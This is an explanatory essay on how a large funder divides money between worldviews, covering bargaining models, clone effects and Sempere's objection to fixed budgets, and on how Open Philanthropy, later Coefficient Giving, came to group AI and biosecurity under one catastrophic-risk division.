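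Another adjustment, giving more to neglected worldviews, is more sensitive to how the funder divides them. Open Philanthropy thought that if 99% of the world's philanthropy followed one of two equally appealing worldviews, there would be an argument for giving more to the other. But almost any worldview looks neglected if the funder defines it narrowly enough. Suppose other donors spend $10 billion a year on A's causes, and all but $50 million of it goes to the causes that A1 favours. A then looks crowded while A2 looks neglected. The funder may be right to give A2 more, but it would see why only after splitting A.

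### A minimum for every bucket

Some of the 2018 reasoning could lead a funder to give each bucket a minimum sum. Open Philanthropy proposed an "outlier opportunities" principle, under which a funder should take an unusually good opportunity under one plausible worldview if doing so means giving up only a modest, ordinary amount of good under another. Its example was a funder dividing $100 million between campaigns for hens and GiveWell's charities. After adjusting for moral weight, each dollar spent on the campaigns does as much good as improving five years of human life, while the charities need $500 to improve one year, so the campaigns are 2,500 times as cost-effective. The funder then learns of a treatment for a rare disease that would improve two million years of human life for $1 million. At two years per dollar, the treatment is 1,000 times as cost-effective as the charities but less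 than half as cost-effective as the hen campaigns. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it anyway.

He suggested that the first money spent under any worldview might often be an outlier opportunity of this kind, because it pays for staff, the very best grants and advice to other donors. If every worldview gets a minimum for this reason, splitting a worldview in two increases its total funding. In the example with a $10 million minimum, splitting A creates a fourth bucket, which takes another $10 million out of the money that the funder divides by credence. A would have received 40% of that $10 million anyway, so it gains the other 60%, or $6 million. In general, the gain is the minimum multiplied by one minus the credence in the worldview. A worldview with 5% credence would gain $9.5 million, so unlikely worldviews gain the most from being split.

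The extra money may be justified if A2 needs its own experts. But Open Philanthropy's stated principle is about opportunities, and dividing A doesn't create new ones. A funder could apply the principle without setting a minimum for each bucket by looking for exceptional grants wherever they occur.

A top-up has a smaller effect than an entry payment. Open Philanthropy planned to add money to its "straightforward charity" bucket only if its other decisions left that kind of giving below 10% of capital. If the $10 million minimum works like this, A1 and A2 get nothing extra, because they already get $20 million each based on their credences. But if the funder splits A into eight parts with 5% credence each, the top-ups raise their total to $80 million and leave B and C with $10 million each.

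### One pool for all grants

Open Philanthropy uses a single pool by default. Relabelling A changes neither the grants nor their scores, so the funder makes the same grants as before.

This is true only if staff score actual grants. Suppose they instead estimate how quickly returns diminish, and use the same curve for every worldview. They would then divide the money equally between A and B. If A were split into A1 and A2, each of the three would get a third, and A's total would rise from half to two thirds. But splitting A should also split its supply of good grants. If each part has half of the supply, its returns should diminish twice as fast, and A's total stays at half.

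A single pool also requires a unit, and the choice of unit can matter more than any label. Open Philanthropy's average of 0.5% of a person per chicken came from measuring value in human lives. If value is measured in chicken lives instead, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and an astronomical number on the other, so the average is astronomical and grants for humans always win. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive, but he thought the lack of a clear principle for choosing between the two should make people hesitate.

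### Near-identical candidates in elections

Splitting can also change who wins a vote. Suppose 60 of 100 voters prefer candidate A to candidate B. If each voter names one candidate, A wins by 60 to 40. If two near-identical candidates, A1 and A2, run instead of A and get 30 votes each, B wins with 40. Splitting can change the result in the same way for a funder that follows My Favourite Theory, which means giving everything to the worldview it considers most likely. This is why A in the table goes from $100 million to nothing.

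Under other voting rules, a side can instead gain by entering more candidates. Suppose 60 voters prefer B and 40 prefer A, and each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their third. If A1 and A2 both run, and every voter ranks A2 just below A1, B gets 120 points from its 60 supporters. A1 gets 80 points from its 40 supporters and 60 as the second choice of everyone else, and wins with 140. Dividing money equally among buckets has a similar effect, since a side gets more money if it has more buckets.

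Voting theorists call candidates clones if every voter ranks them next to each other. A voting method is independent of clones if adding or removing a clone never changes whether the winner comes from that group. Dividing money by credence passes the corresponding test for worldviews, since two exact copies of a worldview A would share the credence that A had. But a funder rarely has exact copies. It usually splits a worldview because the parts recommend different grants, and it must then decide how to divide A's money between them.

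### Bargains between worldviews

So far each bucket has paid only for what its own worldview recommends, which can be wasteful. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to bring people into existence. She should fund a fertility programme if total utilitarianism is right, and a contraception programme if anti-natalism is right. If she splits her money between the two programmes, they cancel out. Malaria nets would do some good under either theory, so spending everything on nets would be better under both.

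Jane could find this solution by imagining a representative for each theory and asking what the two would agree to. Rethink Priorities has described five types of bargain that such representatives might make.

| Type | What the parties agree | Example | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | To fund a project that is neither one's favourite | Two donors with $100 each give $200 to a project that both rank a close second | Few projects rank highly enough with both |
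| Trade | To avoid projects that the other side opposes | A supporter and an opponent of gun control both give to Oxfam instead | Most projects don't harm the other side, so there is often nothing to trade |
| Wager | To move money later, depending on what happens | Catastrophic-risk work gets extra money now, and global health gets a larger sum later if AI advances slowly | The loser can't pay, or finds a more urgent use for the money |
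| Loan | To spend at different times | A cause that can't wait borrows from one that can | The borrower defaults, or the lender's future share shrinks |
| Common cause | To protect a movement that both depend on | Animal advocates fund hen campaigns instead of insect projects that might damage the movement's reputation | The concessions cost more than the movement is worth to them |

Under Rethink Priorities' rule of thumb for compromises, each side must think the shared project is at least half as good as its own favourite. If two parties have equal budgets and returns don't diminish, pooling doubles the money behind the project, which makes up for its being half as good. If returns diminish, the project has to be more than half as good. The threshold also depends on each party's share of the combined budget. If one party brings $40 million and the other $60 million, the first must think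 the project is at least 40% as good as its favourite, and the second at least 60%.

Splitting worldviews affects which bargains are possible. Rethink Priorities expected few compromises between worldviews focused on animals, on people alive now and on future generations, because their priorities have so little in common, but thought compromises might be more frequent within a family of similar worldviews. A single manager for the whole family could fund a shared project without negotiating, and could move money from one year to another without a loan agreement. If the family were split, its members would have to negotiate these arrangements, and one of them might break the agreement. A single funder can enforce agreements between its own buckets, but separate donors may have no way to do so.

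Open Philanthropy also considered a wager in which long-termist buckets would get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing within 100 years turned out to be above one threshold, and near-termist buckets would get more if it turned out to be below another. Even if nobody had made such a deal, the funder could act as though they had. If the risks looked greater than a person would have expected before studying them, it could give long-termist buckets the money they would have won. Open Philanthropy called this a "fairness agreement" and was unsure how to identify such agreements in practice.

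Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace these informal deals with a formula. They treat the moral theories a person finds possible as players in a bargain. For each option, they take the amount by which each theory prefers it to a fallback, raise that gain to the power of the person's credence in the theory, and multiply the results. The person should choose the option with the highest product. This method is a version of the mathematician John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. It doesn't require the theories to share a unit of value, because rescaling one theory's values multiplies every option's product by the same number.

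The formula also passes the clone test. If the funder replaces A, which has 40% credence, with two exact copies that have 20% each, the formula multiplies A's gain to the power 0.2 by itself, which gives A's gain to the power 0.4, as before. In a simple case, A's representative values only money for A's causes, B's values only money for B's, and neither gets anything without an agreement. With 40% credence in A and 60% in B, the product is then highest when A gets 40% of the money, the same share it would get if the funder split the money in proportion to credence.

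With more options, the formula favours compromise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe one option worth 1 to the first theory and 0 to the second, another with the values reversed, and a third worth 0.7 to both. The formula selects the third at any credence in the first theory between 30% and 70%.

The outcome of bargaining depends heavily on the fallback, which is what happens without an agreement. Nobody can observe it, because the theories are only imaginary players. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three possibilities: doing nothing, the worst available outcome for each theory, and a lottery in which one theory decides alone. If the fallback is instead that each worldview keeps an equal bucket, splitting A changes the fallback. If there is also nothing to trade, the parties keep their buckets, so bargaining doesn't stop equal division from depending on how the worldviews are divided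 up.

A proposal that nobody wants can still change the bargain's outcome by lowering a view's fallback. In another example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, a grantmaker is unsure whether animals matter. Cash transfers to poor people score 10 on both views. A programme against an infectious disease scores 15 if animals matter and 9 if they don't. The corresponding scores are 20 and 0 for a vegan leafleting campaign, and −50 and 0 for a cruel experiment on rats. If the grantmaker has equal credence in the two views and uses the worst outcome for each as its fallback, the formula selects the disease programme when the experiment is not an option. Adding the experiment lowers the animal-inclusive view's fallback to −50. That view's gains from the other grants are then all similarly large, and the formula selects cash transfers. They suggest calculating the fallback only from options that no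 other option beats on every view, which excludes the experiment.

They found splitting decisions harder to deal with than splitting worldviews. Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. She has equal credence in a utilitarian theory, which gives far more weight to the donation, and a common-sense theory, which gives far more weight to the killing. If she makes the two decisions separately, the formula's answer is to flip a coin for each, and the expected score under both theories is zero. If she makes them together, its answer is to fund extinction risk reduction and not kill, which scores 9 under both. A funder that negotiated its budget one programme at a time could lose value in the same way.

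The formula also treats dividing a budget 40/60 as no better than a lottery that gives one side a 40% chance of the whole budget and the other a 60% chance. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubted that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy with the lottery. In 2019 they tentatively concluded that bargaining was inferior to at least one way of maximising expected moral value. Their published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), leaves open which approach is better.

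### Whether merged parties gain or lose

Joining forces can weaken people's bargaining position, even though they often form unions and cartels to strengthen it. Suppose three people can share a dollar only if all of them agree, and they settle on a third each. Two of them then bargain as a single party. If the two sides now split the dollar evenly, the pair gets half, and its members receive a quarter each instead of a third. Merging two of three equal buckets follows the same arithmetic.

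The economist John Harsanyi pointed out that a person can do worse when bargaining as a member of a group than alone. Vidal-Puga (2005), in *The Harsanyi paradox and the "right to talk" in bargaining among coalitions*, examines the explanation that people who merge trade their separate "rights to talk" for a single shared one. In his model, the right to talk is the right to make a proposal. If every group has the same chance of making the final proposal, a large group has no more influence than a single outsider. Vidal-Puga instead makes each group's chance proportional to its size.

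Vidal-Puga applies both versions to an economy of three people, two of whom can join forces. With complete information, the two can produce 2.5 units without the third person, and joining raises each one's expected payoff from 1.219 units to 1.25, even under the rule of one chance per group. If private information reduces their joint production to 2 units, joining under that rule lowers each one's expected payoff from 1.135 to 1.125. Making chances proportional to size raises the expected payoff from joining to 1.167, which removes the paradox in this example.

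But counting members creates an incentive to recruit people who contribute nothing. Suppose two people can produce one unit together and nothing apart, so each gets half. One of them then forms a group with a third person who adds nothing. Vidal-Puga's formula gives this group two-thirds and the other producer a third. He argues that such members may bring bargaining power, but a funder would hardly want a worldview to gain money by joining with one that contributes nothing. Weighting worldviews by credence avoids both problems, because merged worldviews keep their combined weight and adding a worldview in which the funder has no credence doesn't increase a group's share.

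### Sempere's objection to fixed buckets

Allocating money by credence stops relabelling from changing a worldview's total, but the money may still be in the wrong bucket at the wrong time. In *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, Nuno Sempere (2023) considers a funder that gives each cause the same amount every year. The funder's choices imply an exchange rate between what the causes achieve, and he argues that this rate will be inconsistent from one year to the next.

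He calls the two kinds of good "greens" and "reds". The first year's figures below are his, and the second year's are invented to complete the example.

| | Last $1 million funded | Next $1 million, left unfunded |
|---|---|---|
| Green, year 1 | 10 greens | 5 greens |
| Red, year 1 | 3 reds | 2 reds |
| Green, year 2 | 2 greens | 1 green |
| Red, year 2 | 12 reds | 10 reds |

In the first year, the funder buys 10 greens when the same money would have bought 2 more reds, so a green seems to be worth at least 0.2 reds. It also buys 3 reds instead of 5 more greens, so a green seems to be worth at most 0.6 reds. In the second year it buys 2 greens instead of 10 more reds, which makes sense only if a green is worth at least 5 reds.

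Now suppose the funder moves $1 million from the red bucket to the green one in the first year and moves it back in the second. It loses 3 reds and gains 5 greens in the first year, then loses 2 greens and gains 10 reds in the second. It ends up with 3 more greens and 7 more reds for the same money, which is better at any exchange rate between the two. Economists call this a Pareto improvement. Each additional bucket with a fixed budget creates more chances to miss such trades, so splitting can be wasteful even when it leaves every worldview's total unchanged.

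Sempere acknowledged Open Philanthropy's system was probably more sophisticated. Trading between buckets could fix this particular flaw, but he disliked exchange rates that depended on each side's negotiating skill or stubbornness. He preferred that funders estimate how much they value different outcomes and equalise marginal returns across causes and years. He admitted this wasn't yet possible, because estimates were fairly advanced for global health but very rudimentary for speculative work on the long term.

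In the comments, Richard Ngo replied that the flaw came from fixing annual budgets and would also arise within a single worldview. Each worldview could solve it by saving or by borrowing from its own future budget. The example supports him. If the green bucket spends $1 million of its second-year money in the first year, it gains 5 greens and loses 2. If the red bucket saves $1 million for the second year, it loses 3 reds and gains 10. The result is the same as with the trade, as long as someone will lend the green bucket the money. Sempere called this a good point but still wanted a consistent exchange rate. He added that some attractive bets between worldviews would stake a whole budget, which a bucket couldn't do by borrowing from its own future.

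Ngo favoured trade as well, but he warned against letting a worldview's supporters judge its urgency. He imagined supporters of AI risk work becoming more alarmed every year and borrowing more and more from the factory-farming bucket, promising to repay when they calmed down, which might never happen. The separate bucket exists partly to protect work on factory farming in case the AI worldview is completely wrong. Supporters of the AI worldview could agree in advance on what would make them more or less alarmed, but Ngo thought that making those predictions would take a lot of new intellectual work. Sempere found not trading unappealing, because the funder would give up more and more risk reduction, as estimated by supporters of the AI worldview, for each unit of animal welfare.

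He also asked what an animal bucket would do if only one koala were left alive, and thought it would spend everything on the koala even if the money could help vastly more people. Michael St Jules replied that this problem arises when the funder defines buckets by cause. People with an animal-inclusive worldview also care about humans, so they would stop spending on the koala and help people instead. Open Philanthropy had an animal-inclusive bucket and no animal-only one, and Sempere accepted the point. St Jules also thought that Sempere's proposal to estimate a single set of values assumed away much of the problem of moral uncertainty, since people may have no single best way to combine the value systems they find plausible.

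Karthik Tadepalli argued that if animal welfare funding went from $100 million to $20 million and then to $300 million, organisations in the field would struggle to keep going. Open Philanthropy had given similar reasons for keeping budgets stable and making large changes gradually over several years. Sempere agreed that stability was needed and suggested that funders could rebalance every few years instead of continually.

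## How AI and biosecurity came to share a budget

Open Philanthropy put AI and biosecurity in the same category about four years before it described its worldview buckets. The two have stayed together since, but the category first meant a type of threat, then a list of what people with certain beliefs would fund, and finally a department.

### A type of threat

In 2014 Open Philanthropy was still a project inside GiveWell and was looking for causes it could fund for several years. Its staff felt they had learned how to investigate two "types of causes", global catastrophic risks and US policy issues, and they hoped to make substantial commitments in both by the end of the year. They said such a commitment would probably mean at least one person spending much of their time on a cause, with $5 million to $30 million a year to give away.

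Both types were kinds of problem, not worldviews. Long-term thinking still influenced the interest in catastrophes. In a post from this period that Coefficient Giving still hosts, Nick Beckstead wrote that a major reason for the interest was that a severe enough catastrophe might put civilisation on a worse long-term path. It also wasn't obvious that catastrophic risks should be one category. GiveWell (2014) wrote that it didn't know whether a philanthropist should work on individual risks, such as nuclear or biological weapons, or on catastrophic risk in general, though it had a somewhat better idea of what money could achieve for individual risks.

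Berger's *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas* (2014) compared the candidates by three criteria: importance, crowdedness (how much attention a problem already gets) and tractability (how much a funder could do about it). As a group, catastrophic risks were rated as important and uncrowded. Governments and insurers tended to neglect them, partly because the benefits of preventing a catastrophe are spread thinly over everyone alive and partly because future generations can't hold today's institutions to account. The risks scored badly on tractability, since humanity has little experience with such events and a funder would struggle to know if it had reduced the risk.

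| Risk | How dangerous it looked in 2014 | Room for a new funder |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | About a 1 in 100,000 chance of a possible global catastrophe in the next century | Little, as NASA already tracked most large ones |
| Volcanic eruptions | Less than a 1% chance per century of one that causes major crop failures | Little, as nobody could prevent them or predict them well |
| Antibiotic resistance | A growing health problem, but unlikely to threaten civilisation | Other funders would probably act |
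| Geomagnetic storms | Disputed, with estimates ranging from regional blackouts to a global one lasting years | Unclear until experts understood the danger better |
| Nuclear weapons | Extreme | Less, with tens of millions of philanthropic dollars a year |
| Climate change | Possibly much worse than expected | Less, with hundreds of millions a year from US philanthropy |
| Biosecurity | Natural pandemics now, engineered ones later | Large, with only one US foundation known to be active |
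| Geoengineering | Conflict or harm if countries tried to cool the planet | Large, with about $10 million a year worldwide |
| AI | Possibly extreme, but most researchers seemed unconcerned | Probably large, though the investigation had only begun |

Berger worried less about natural risks than man-made ones, partly because humanity has survived natural risks for so long. If humanity had faced a 10% chance of extinction every 10,000 years, its chance of surviving 30 such periods would have been 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4%. Our species is several hundred thousand years old, so the natural risk is probably lower than that. A known weakness of this argument is that only a species that survived could make it. But the figures for particular natural risks were also low. An asteroid large enough to possibly cause a global catastrophe hits Earth about once in 700,000 years, or a chance of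 about 1 in 7,000 per century. NASA had already found 93% of such asteroids near Earth, and none was on course to hit it in the next few centuries. The remaining 7% account for the figure of 1 in 100,000. There is no similarly reassuring evidence about technologies that are only decades old or don't exist yet.

Biosecurity, geoengineering research and AI were the leading contenders, in that order. Berger thought all three could do enough harm to change civilisation's long-term course, with a probability of perhaps 1% or more over the next 50 to 100 years. They also received very little philanthropic money. Nuclear weapons were as dangerous, but that field was more crowded. Biosecurity came first because it combined a credible present threat, especially flu pandemics, with a more speculative future one, in a fairly coherent programme. A philanthropist might also be able to influence US government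 spending on biosecurity, which was about $5 billion in 2012.

AI was the most doubtful of the three. Berger was inclined to defer to the majority of AI researchers, who didn't seem to regard powerful autonomous agents as a substantial risk, but he hadn't seen a rigorous public assessment that supported their lack of concern. He thought one might be worth funding even if it proved them right. Karnofsky added a note saying he found AI considerably more promising. He agreed there might be little useful work to do yet, but thought the stakes were high enough to justify trying even if the chance of having any effect was low. The two men compared the same risks by the same criteria but disagreed about how far to act on a small chance of a huge effect. Four years later, Open Philanthropy treated a similar disagreement as part of what separates long-termists from near-termists.

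The case for funding work on AI risk became stronger early in 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, held a conference on AI, and two people attended on Open Philanthropy's behalf. An open letter published afterwards convinced Open Philanthropy that many relevant experts saw real risks and thought useful preparatory research was possible. Elon Musk then committed $10 million to such research. This made AI look more important, but also made it harder to tell how much money the field still needed.

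Biosecurity remained the top priority, mainly for practical reasons. Open Philanthropy considered it the most threatening risk on the list, "with the possible exception of artificial intelligence". It was also a large and complicated field, with governments, companies and charities to fund or influence, so it suited a full-time specialist. AI, which had few places to give, went into a second group with geoengineering, geomagnetic storms and projects that might reduce several risks at once, such as improving food security. Nobody had yet paired AI with biosecurity.

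The list became shorter over the following year. In September 2015, GiveWell's *Open Philanthropy Project Update* (2015) still grouped progress under US policy and global catastrophic risks, and listed the new farm animal welfare hire under US policy. In Coefficient Giving's *Our Progress in 2015 and Plans for 2016*, Daniel Dewey was to work on AI full-time, and Beckstead and others were to spend much of their time on it. Biosecurity was one of several other areas each expected to receive at least $10 million in grants. By March 2016, Open Philanthropy's *Global catastrophic risks* (2016) listed only two focus areas, biosecurity and AI.

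The doubts Open Philanthropy expressed in 2015 suggest why the others dropped out. A specialist in geoengineering might have had to create interest among researchers who weren't asking for money, and staff weren't sure this was wise. They also didn't want to fund protection against geomagnetic storms until they knew more about the damage a severe one could do. AI and biosecurity ended up together because they were the two that survived this selection process, which didn't require them to have anything else in common, such as experts or remedies.

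### What a set of beliefs recommends

In 2018 Open Philanthropy grouped the two causes under a belief, long-termism, instead of a type of threat, which gave them a new justification. A long-termist bucket could in principle pay for anything that improved civilisation's long-run prospects. Open Philanthropy's examples included biosecurity and causes that improve decision-making in general. It thought that reducing catastrophic risks, which then meant mainly AI and biosecurity, was some of the most promising work by the long-termist standard, but said that other work, such as promoting international peace and cooperation, could also qualify.

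Under the new standard, some of the earlier reasons for funding biosecurity counted for less. In 2015, Open Philanthropy saw an advantage in projects that prepared for both natural pandemics and the misuse of synthetic biology. Visible short-term benefits could help sustain the long-term work, although they could also distract from it. Those short-term benefits do not count directly in a long-termist bucket. A better flu vaccine that saved thousands of lives a year would score well in a near-termist bucket, but it would matter in a long-termist one only if it also made a civilisation-threatening pandemic less likely.

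Open Philanthropy expected to allocate at least half of all capital to long-termist work as a whole, which it called a "cluster" of buckets. It didn't say whether AI and biosecurity would share a bucket or have one each. It expected to refine the allocation over time and thought its giving might not peak for ten years or more, so the figure wasn't a budget for any particular year. According to Berger's *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, about 30% of its funding through 2022 had gone to long-termist areas, and a shortage of good opportunities had been the main limit.

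### Two departments

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had divided its staff by worldview. It promoted Berger to co-chief executive alongside Karnofsky, and both reported directly to the board. Karnofsky kept AI, biosecurity and efforts to get more people working to protect the long-run future. Berger took global health, scientific research, farm animal welfare, criminal justice reform and the search for new causes.

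Open Philanthropy renamed Berger's side from "near-termist" to "Global Health and Wellbeing". It wanted a name that described the outcomes this work aimed at, and it thought the old one wrongly implied that the staff didn't value future generations. Karnofsky's side kept the name "longtermist", which describes a philosophical position.

Open Philanthropy distinguished the departments mostly by evidence. The Global Health and Wellbeing team gave more weight to track records and expected its work to have recognisable effects within about ten years. The longtermist team worked on problems with thin evidence, and it might not be clear for decades whether some of its main assumptions were right. The teams also tended to use different measures, similar to those of the 2018 buckets. The boundary therefore followed the speculation and metric tests more closely than the moral-premises test. Even the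 speculation test had exceptions, because Berger's side also funded policy advocacy and scientific research that was unlikely to succeed but would have large benefits if it did.

The new boundary divided pandemic prevention between the two sides. Among the grants of 2022, Berger listed research on far-ultraviolet light, which can reduce the airborne spread of disease, under biosecurity on the longtermist side. But he listed work on antivirals against henipaviruses under scientific research, which was part of Global Health and Wellbeing. Pandemic Antiviral Discovery, a joint programme with the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations, also belonged to Global Health and Wellbeing. A grant's department depended on which team had found it and what standard that team used. The funder had also split its support for the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible,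 into a longtermist programme and a Global Health and Wellbeing one.

A fall in the stock market made the boundary more important. Open Philanthropy's available assets lost almost half their value in 2022, just as the longtermist areas had become able to use more money. Berger wrote in May 2023 that this made trade-offs between the two portfolios much more direct. He planned to settle on a "house view" of how to divide assets between worldviews by the end of the year. He treated the split between portfolios and the split between worldviews as the same question, which shows how closely the departments had become identified with the worldviews.

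### From longtermism to global catastrophic risks

The word "longtermism" disappeared from the department's name soon afterwards. Berger was still using it in May 2023, but on 26 September Open Philanthropy advertised new roles on its "Global Catastrophic Risks Team". The programme called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)" became Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building. On its new page, Open Philanthropy said the risks "could endanger billions of people", a concern people can share without being longtermists. The page also mentioned protecting the future of civilisation.

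The leadership changed in the same year. Karnofsky had gone on leave in March to work on AI safety. In an autumn newsletter, Open Philanthropy announced that Berger was now sole chief executive, Karnofsky was director of AI strategy and Emily Oehlsen would lead Global Health and Wellbeing. The annual review of March 2024, *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, reported that the funder had revised its priorities to expand its work on catastrophic risks. The catastrophic-risks department now had four programmes: AI, biosecurity, forecasting and capacity building.

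Tom Barnes objected to this kind of relabelling in *Mildly against the Longtermism --> GCR shift* (2023), a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had noticed several organisations doing it and guessed that their motive was almost entirely public relations. He accepted that it might lead more people to support work on AI and pandemics, which long-termists should welcome. But he thought the new label hid distinctions that matter to them. A catastrophe that kills 99% of people is very different from one that kills everyone, if the survivors can rebuild. And a civilisation that avoids every catastrophe might still achieve only 1% of its potential. In that case, raising it from 1% to 100% would be worth 99 times as much as preventing its extinction.

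Barnes also raised a problem for worldview diversification. He thought reducing catastrophic risks was probably not the most cost-effective way to help people and animals alive today. If he was wrong, and it was better than global health even on that measure, he couldn't see why anyone would still give to global health or animal charities. Donors would no longer be hedging between worldviews, because the same cause would be best under both. If he was right, the case for reducing these risks still depended on long-termism, and people who had joined for other reasons might not leave if long-termism turned out to be false. He also thought it somewhat deceptive to persuade people with one reason while acting on another.

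A researcher at Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to effective charities, replied under Barnes's post. The organisation had renamed one of its cause areas from "creating a better future" to "reducing global catastrophic risks", and the researcher said public relations was not the motive. Giving What We Can thinks of a high-impact cause area as a collection of causes that offers promising opportunities to donors with a variety of worldviews. One donor may want to prevent extinction for the sake of future generations, while another thinks catastrophes in the next few decades are likely and preventable enough that preventing them is the best way to help people alive now. The researcher was also happy to include recommendations that made sense only to long-termists.

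Other replies supported the idea of a coalition. One technical AI safety worker said they weren't a long-termist and expected more such colleagues. Someone from the Effective Institutions Project said its rough calculations favoured preventing catastrophes even over ten years, at least for people comfortable with very uncertain estimates. The calculations left out animals, so they only partly addressed Barnes's point. Another participant thought the main difference between donors was how far they would follow strange arguments, not whether they counted future people.

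Giving What We Can's reply defends the name well, but it turns the category from a worldview into a cause area, meaning a set of grants that people with different beliefs can all support. A funder can't assign a credence to a set of grants as it can to long-termism, so it can't give the category money in proportion to credence. It would instead have to decide how much of each worldview's money should go to catastrophic risks. Near-termists might contribute some of theirs, and long-termists might spend some of theirs on making the future better instead of preventing catastrophes. Coefficient Giving doesn't follow this approach fully, because it still lists Global Catastrophic Risk as one of its four worldviews.

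### Three funds and one division

Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (October 2025) announced that the funder had renamed its programme on Potential Risks from Advanced AI to Navigating Transformative AI. Because its AI grants focused mainly on reducing risks, some people mistakenly thought that it opposed AI development or technology in general, and it wanted to correct this. Staff also wanted to be able to support work on AI's potential benefits, although the vast majority of their grants still aimed to prevent catastrophes. A footnote suggested that work on benefits could count as reducing the risk that humanity misses the best outcomes, but under such a broad definition of risk, almost any worthwhile project would count.

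When the programmes became funds a month later, three of them came from the old category. Navigating Transformative AI and Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness each cover one cause. The third, described in Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, supports work outside the other two, including academic research, career support and projects that strengthen the effective altruism movement. The funds don't match the teams exactly. The capacity-building team kept its members and its work, but its grants now come from both the AI fund and the third fund.

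An outside donor can therefore give to AI without giving to biosecurity, but the staff for both still work in one division. Coefficient Giving's *[CLOSED] GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a job advertisement from the spring of 2026, describes a Global Catastrophic Risks division with an executive team led by Emily Oehlsen and George Rosenfeld. The team sets strategy for all the programmes and influences which parts of the field get priority.

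Oehlsen is Coefficient Giving's president and leads its work on AI and biosecurity, according to its staff profile *Emily Oehlsen*. Rosenfeld is her deputy and directly oversees technical AI safety and capacity building, according to Coefficient Giving's *George Rosenfeld*. Oehlsen wrote for Coefficient Giving in September 2026 that she had been in charge for 18 months. She previously ran Global Health and Wellbeing, so she has managed both sides of the divide that Open Philanthropy drew in 2021. Berger has also changed his views while leading the organisation. He wrote in his annual letter of March 2026 that he had at first doubted whether AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues believed. Their careers suggest that the division is now defined more by management than by shared convictions.

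US AI policy is an exception to the joint management. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving put it under the same person as government relations and the Abundance & Growth Fund, which works on economic growth and scientific progress, according to *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). Luke Muehlhauser, who had previously run US AI policy, kept AI governance and international policy. US policy, one of the two types of cause in 2014, is now being used again to organise part of the AI work.

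Coefficient Giving's public documents show that AI and biosecurity share managers, but not that they share a fixed sum of money. In his March letter for Coefficient Giving, Berger wrote that "we still face some zero-sum budget decisions across worldviews and funds". The words "and funds" imply that a dollar for AI might leave less for other funds within the same worldview, such as biosecurity, as well as for global health. But he didn't say which funds compete or who decides between them. He added that nearly every fund had a higher budget in 2026, and that staff should focus less on marginal trade-offs and more on ambitious goals.

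The closest thing to a joint budget is a forecast from the spring, when Coefficient Giving expected to give around $1 billion through its AI and biosecurity funds in 2026. By September, it expected AI safety alone to pass that figure, and biosecurity had already received more than twice as much as in all of 2025. Both causes grew, so the forecast was not a fixed limit under which more money for one would have meant less for the other. Coefficient Giving also said that its biggest constraint was people rather than funding. If so, AI and biosecurity may compete more for new staff and for their leaders' attention than for money, at least while budgets are rising.

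Coefficient Giving publishes fixed sums for some of its other work. In November 2026, it promised $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grantmaking in 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028 (Reid, 2026, *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*). AI and biosecurity have no comparable public commitment, either separately or together. Money can also move from their side of the portfolio to other causes. In October 2026, the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets, announced that it would receive future equity from Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity investments (*Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments*, 2026).

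## Whether AI and biosecurity belong in one budget

AI and biosecurity ended up in one category largely because the same selection process picked both, but a pairing that began for practical reasons may still be a good one. Three points support it: a funder can judge both causes by how much each dollar reduces the chance of catastrophe, a person can believe in both dangers at once, and AI may make biological attacks easier. The objections are mostly about evidence. People disagree much more about the danger from AI than about the danger from pandemics, and if the estimates for AI are wrong, a shared budget could mistakenly take money from biosecurity.

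### One measure for both

In 2021, Cotra told 80,000 Hours that AI was probably the bigger problem, but that Open Philanthropy's last dollar spent on AI would probably do less good than the same dollar spent on biosecurity. This was her reason for funding both.

Staff were interested in the final dollar because every dollar granted today has to do more good than that one. A funder that takes the best opportunities first will spend its last dollar, perhaps decades from now, on its least valuable grant. If staff knew how much good that grant would do, they could fund everything better than it each year and save the remaining money.

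Cotra looked for a single project that could spend billions of dollars without its returns falling much, to set a lower limit for long-termist giving. Her model was GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor people and could use almost any sum. She chose research to speed up the response to new pathogens because biotechnology is expensive and many scientists already work in it, whereas AI safety was a small field and its work was mostly thinking.

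Cotra's estimate assumed that civilisation will eventually be able to detect and treat new diseases within weeks, and that money could bring this forward by several months or a year. The benefit is the biological existential risk that the technology would remove during that time. The estimate came to about $200 trillion per world saved. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose $10 billion brings the technology forward by one year, the chance of a civilisation-ending pandemic in that year is 1 in 10,000, and the technology would prevent half of such pandemics. The money then reduces the risk by 1 in 20,000, so the cost per world saved is 20,000 times $10 billion, or $200 trillion. If the yearly risk were 1 in 100,000 instead, the cost would be ten times as high.

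Cotra thought $200 trillion was a good price, since it is less than two years of the world's economic output. But she meant the figure to be conservative, and she used it mainly to check that a long-termist bucket could spend all of Open Philanthropy's money on something reasonable. She had no comparable figure for AI yet because she had only just begun that estimate. For it, she assumed ten AI projects would each take a tenth of the money, and she aimed for a best guess instead of a lower limit. She also said that AI currently seemed more cost-effective than the biosecurity project. That is consistent with her view of the final dollar if the best AI grants were excellent but would soon run out. Both statements were informed guesses, and only two or three people at Open Philanthropy thought about biosecurity at the time.

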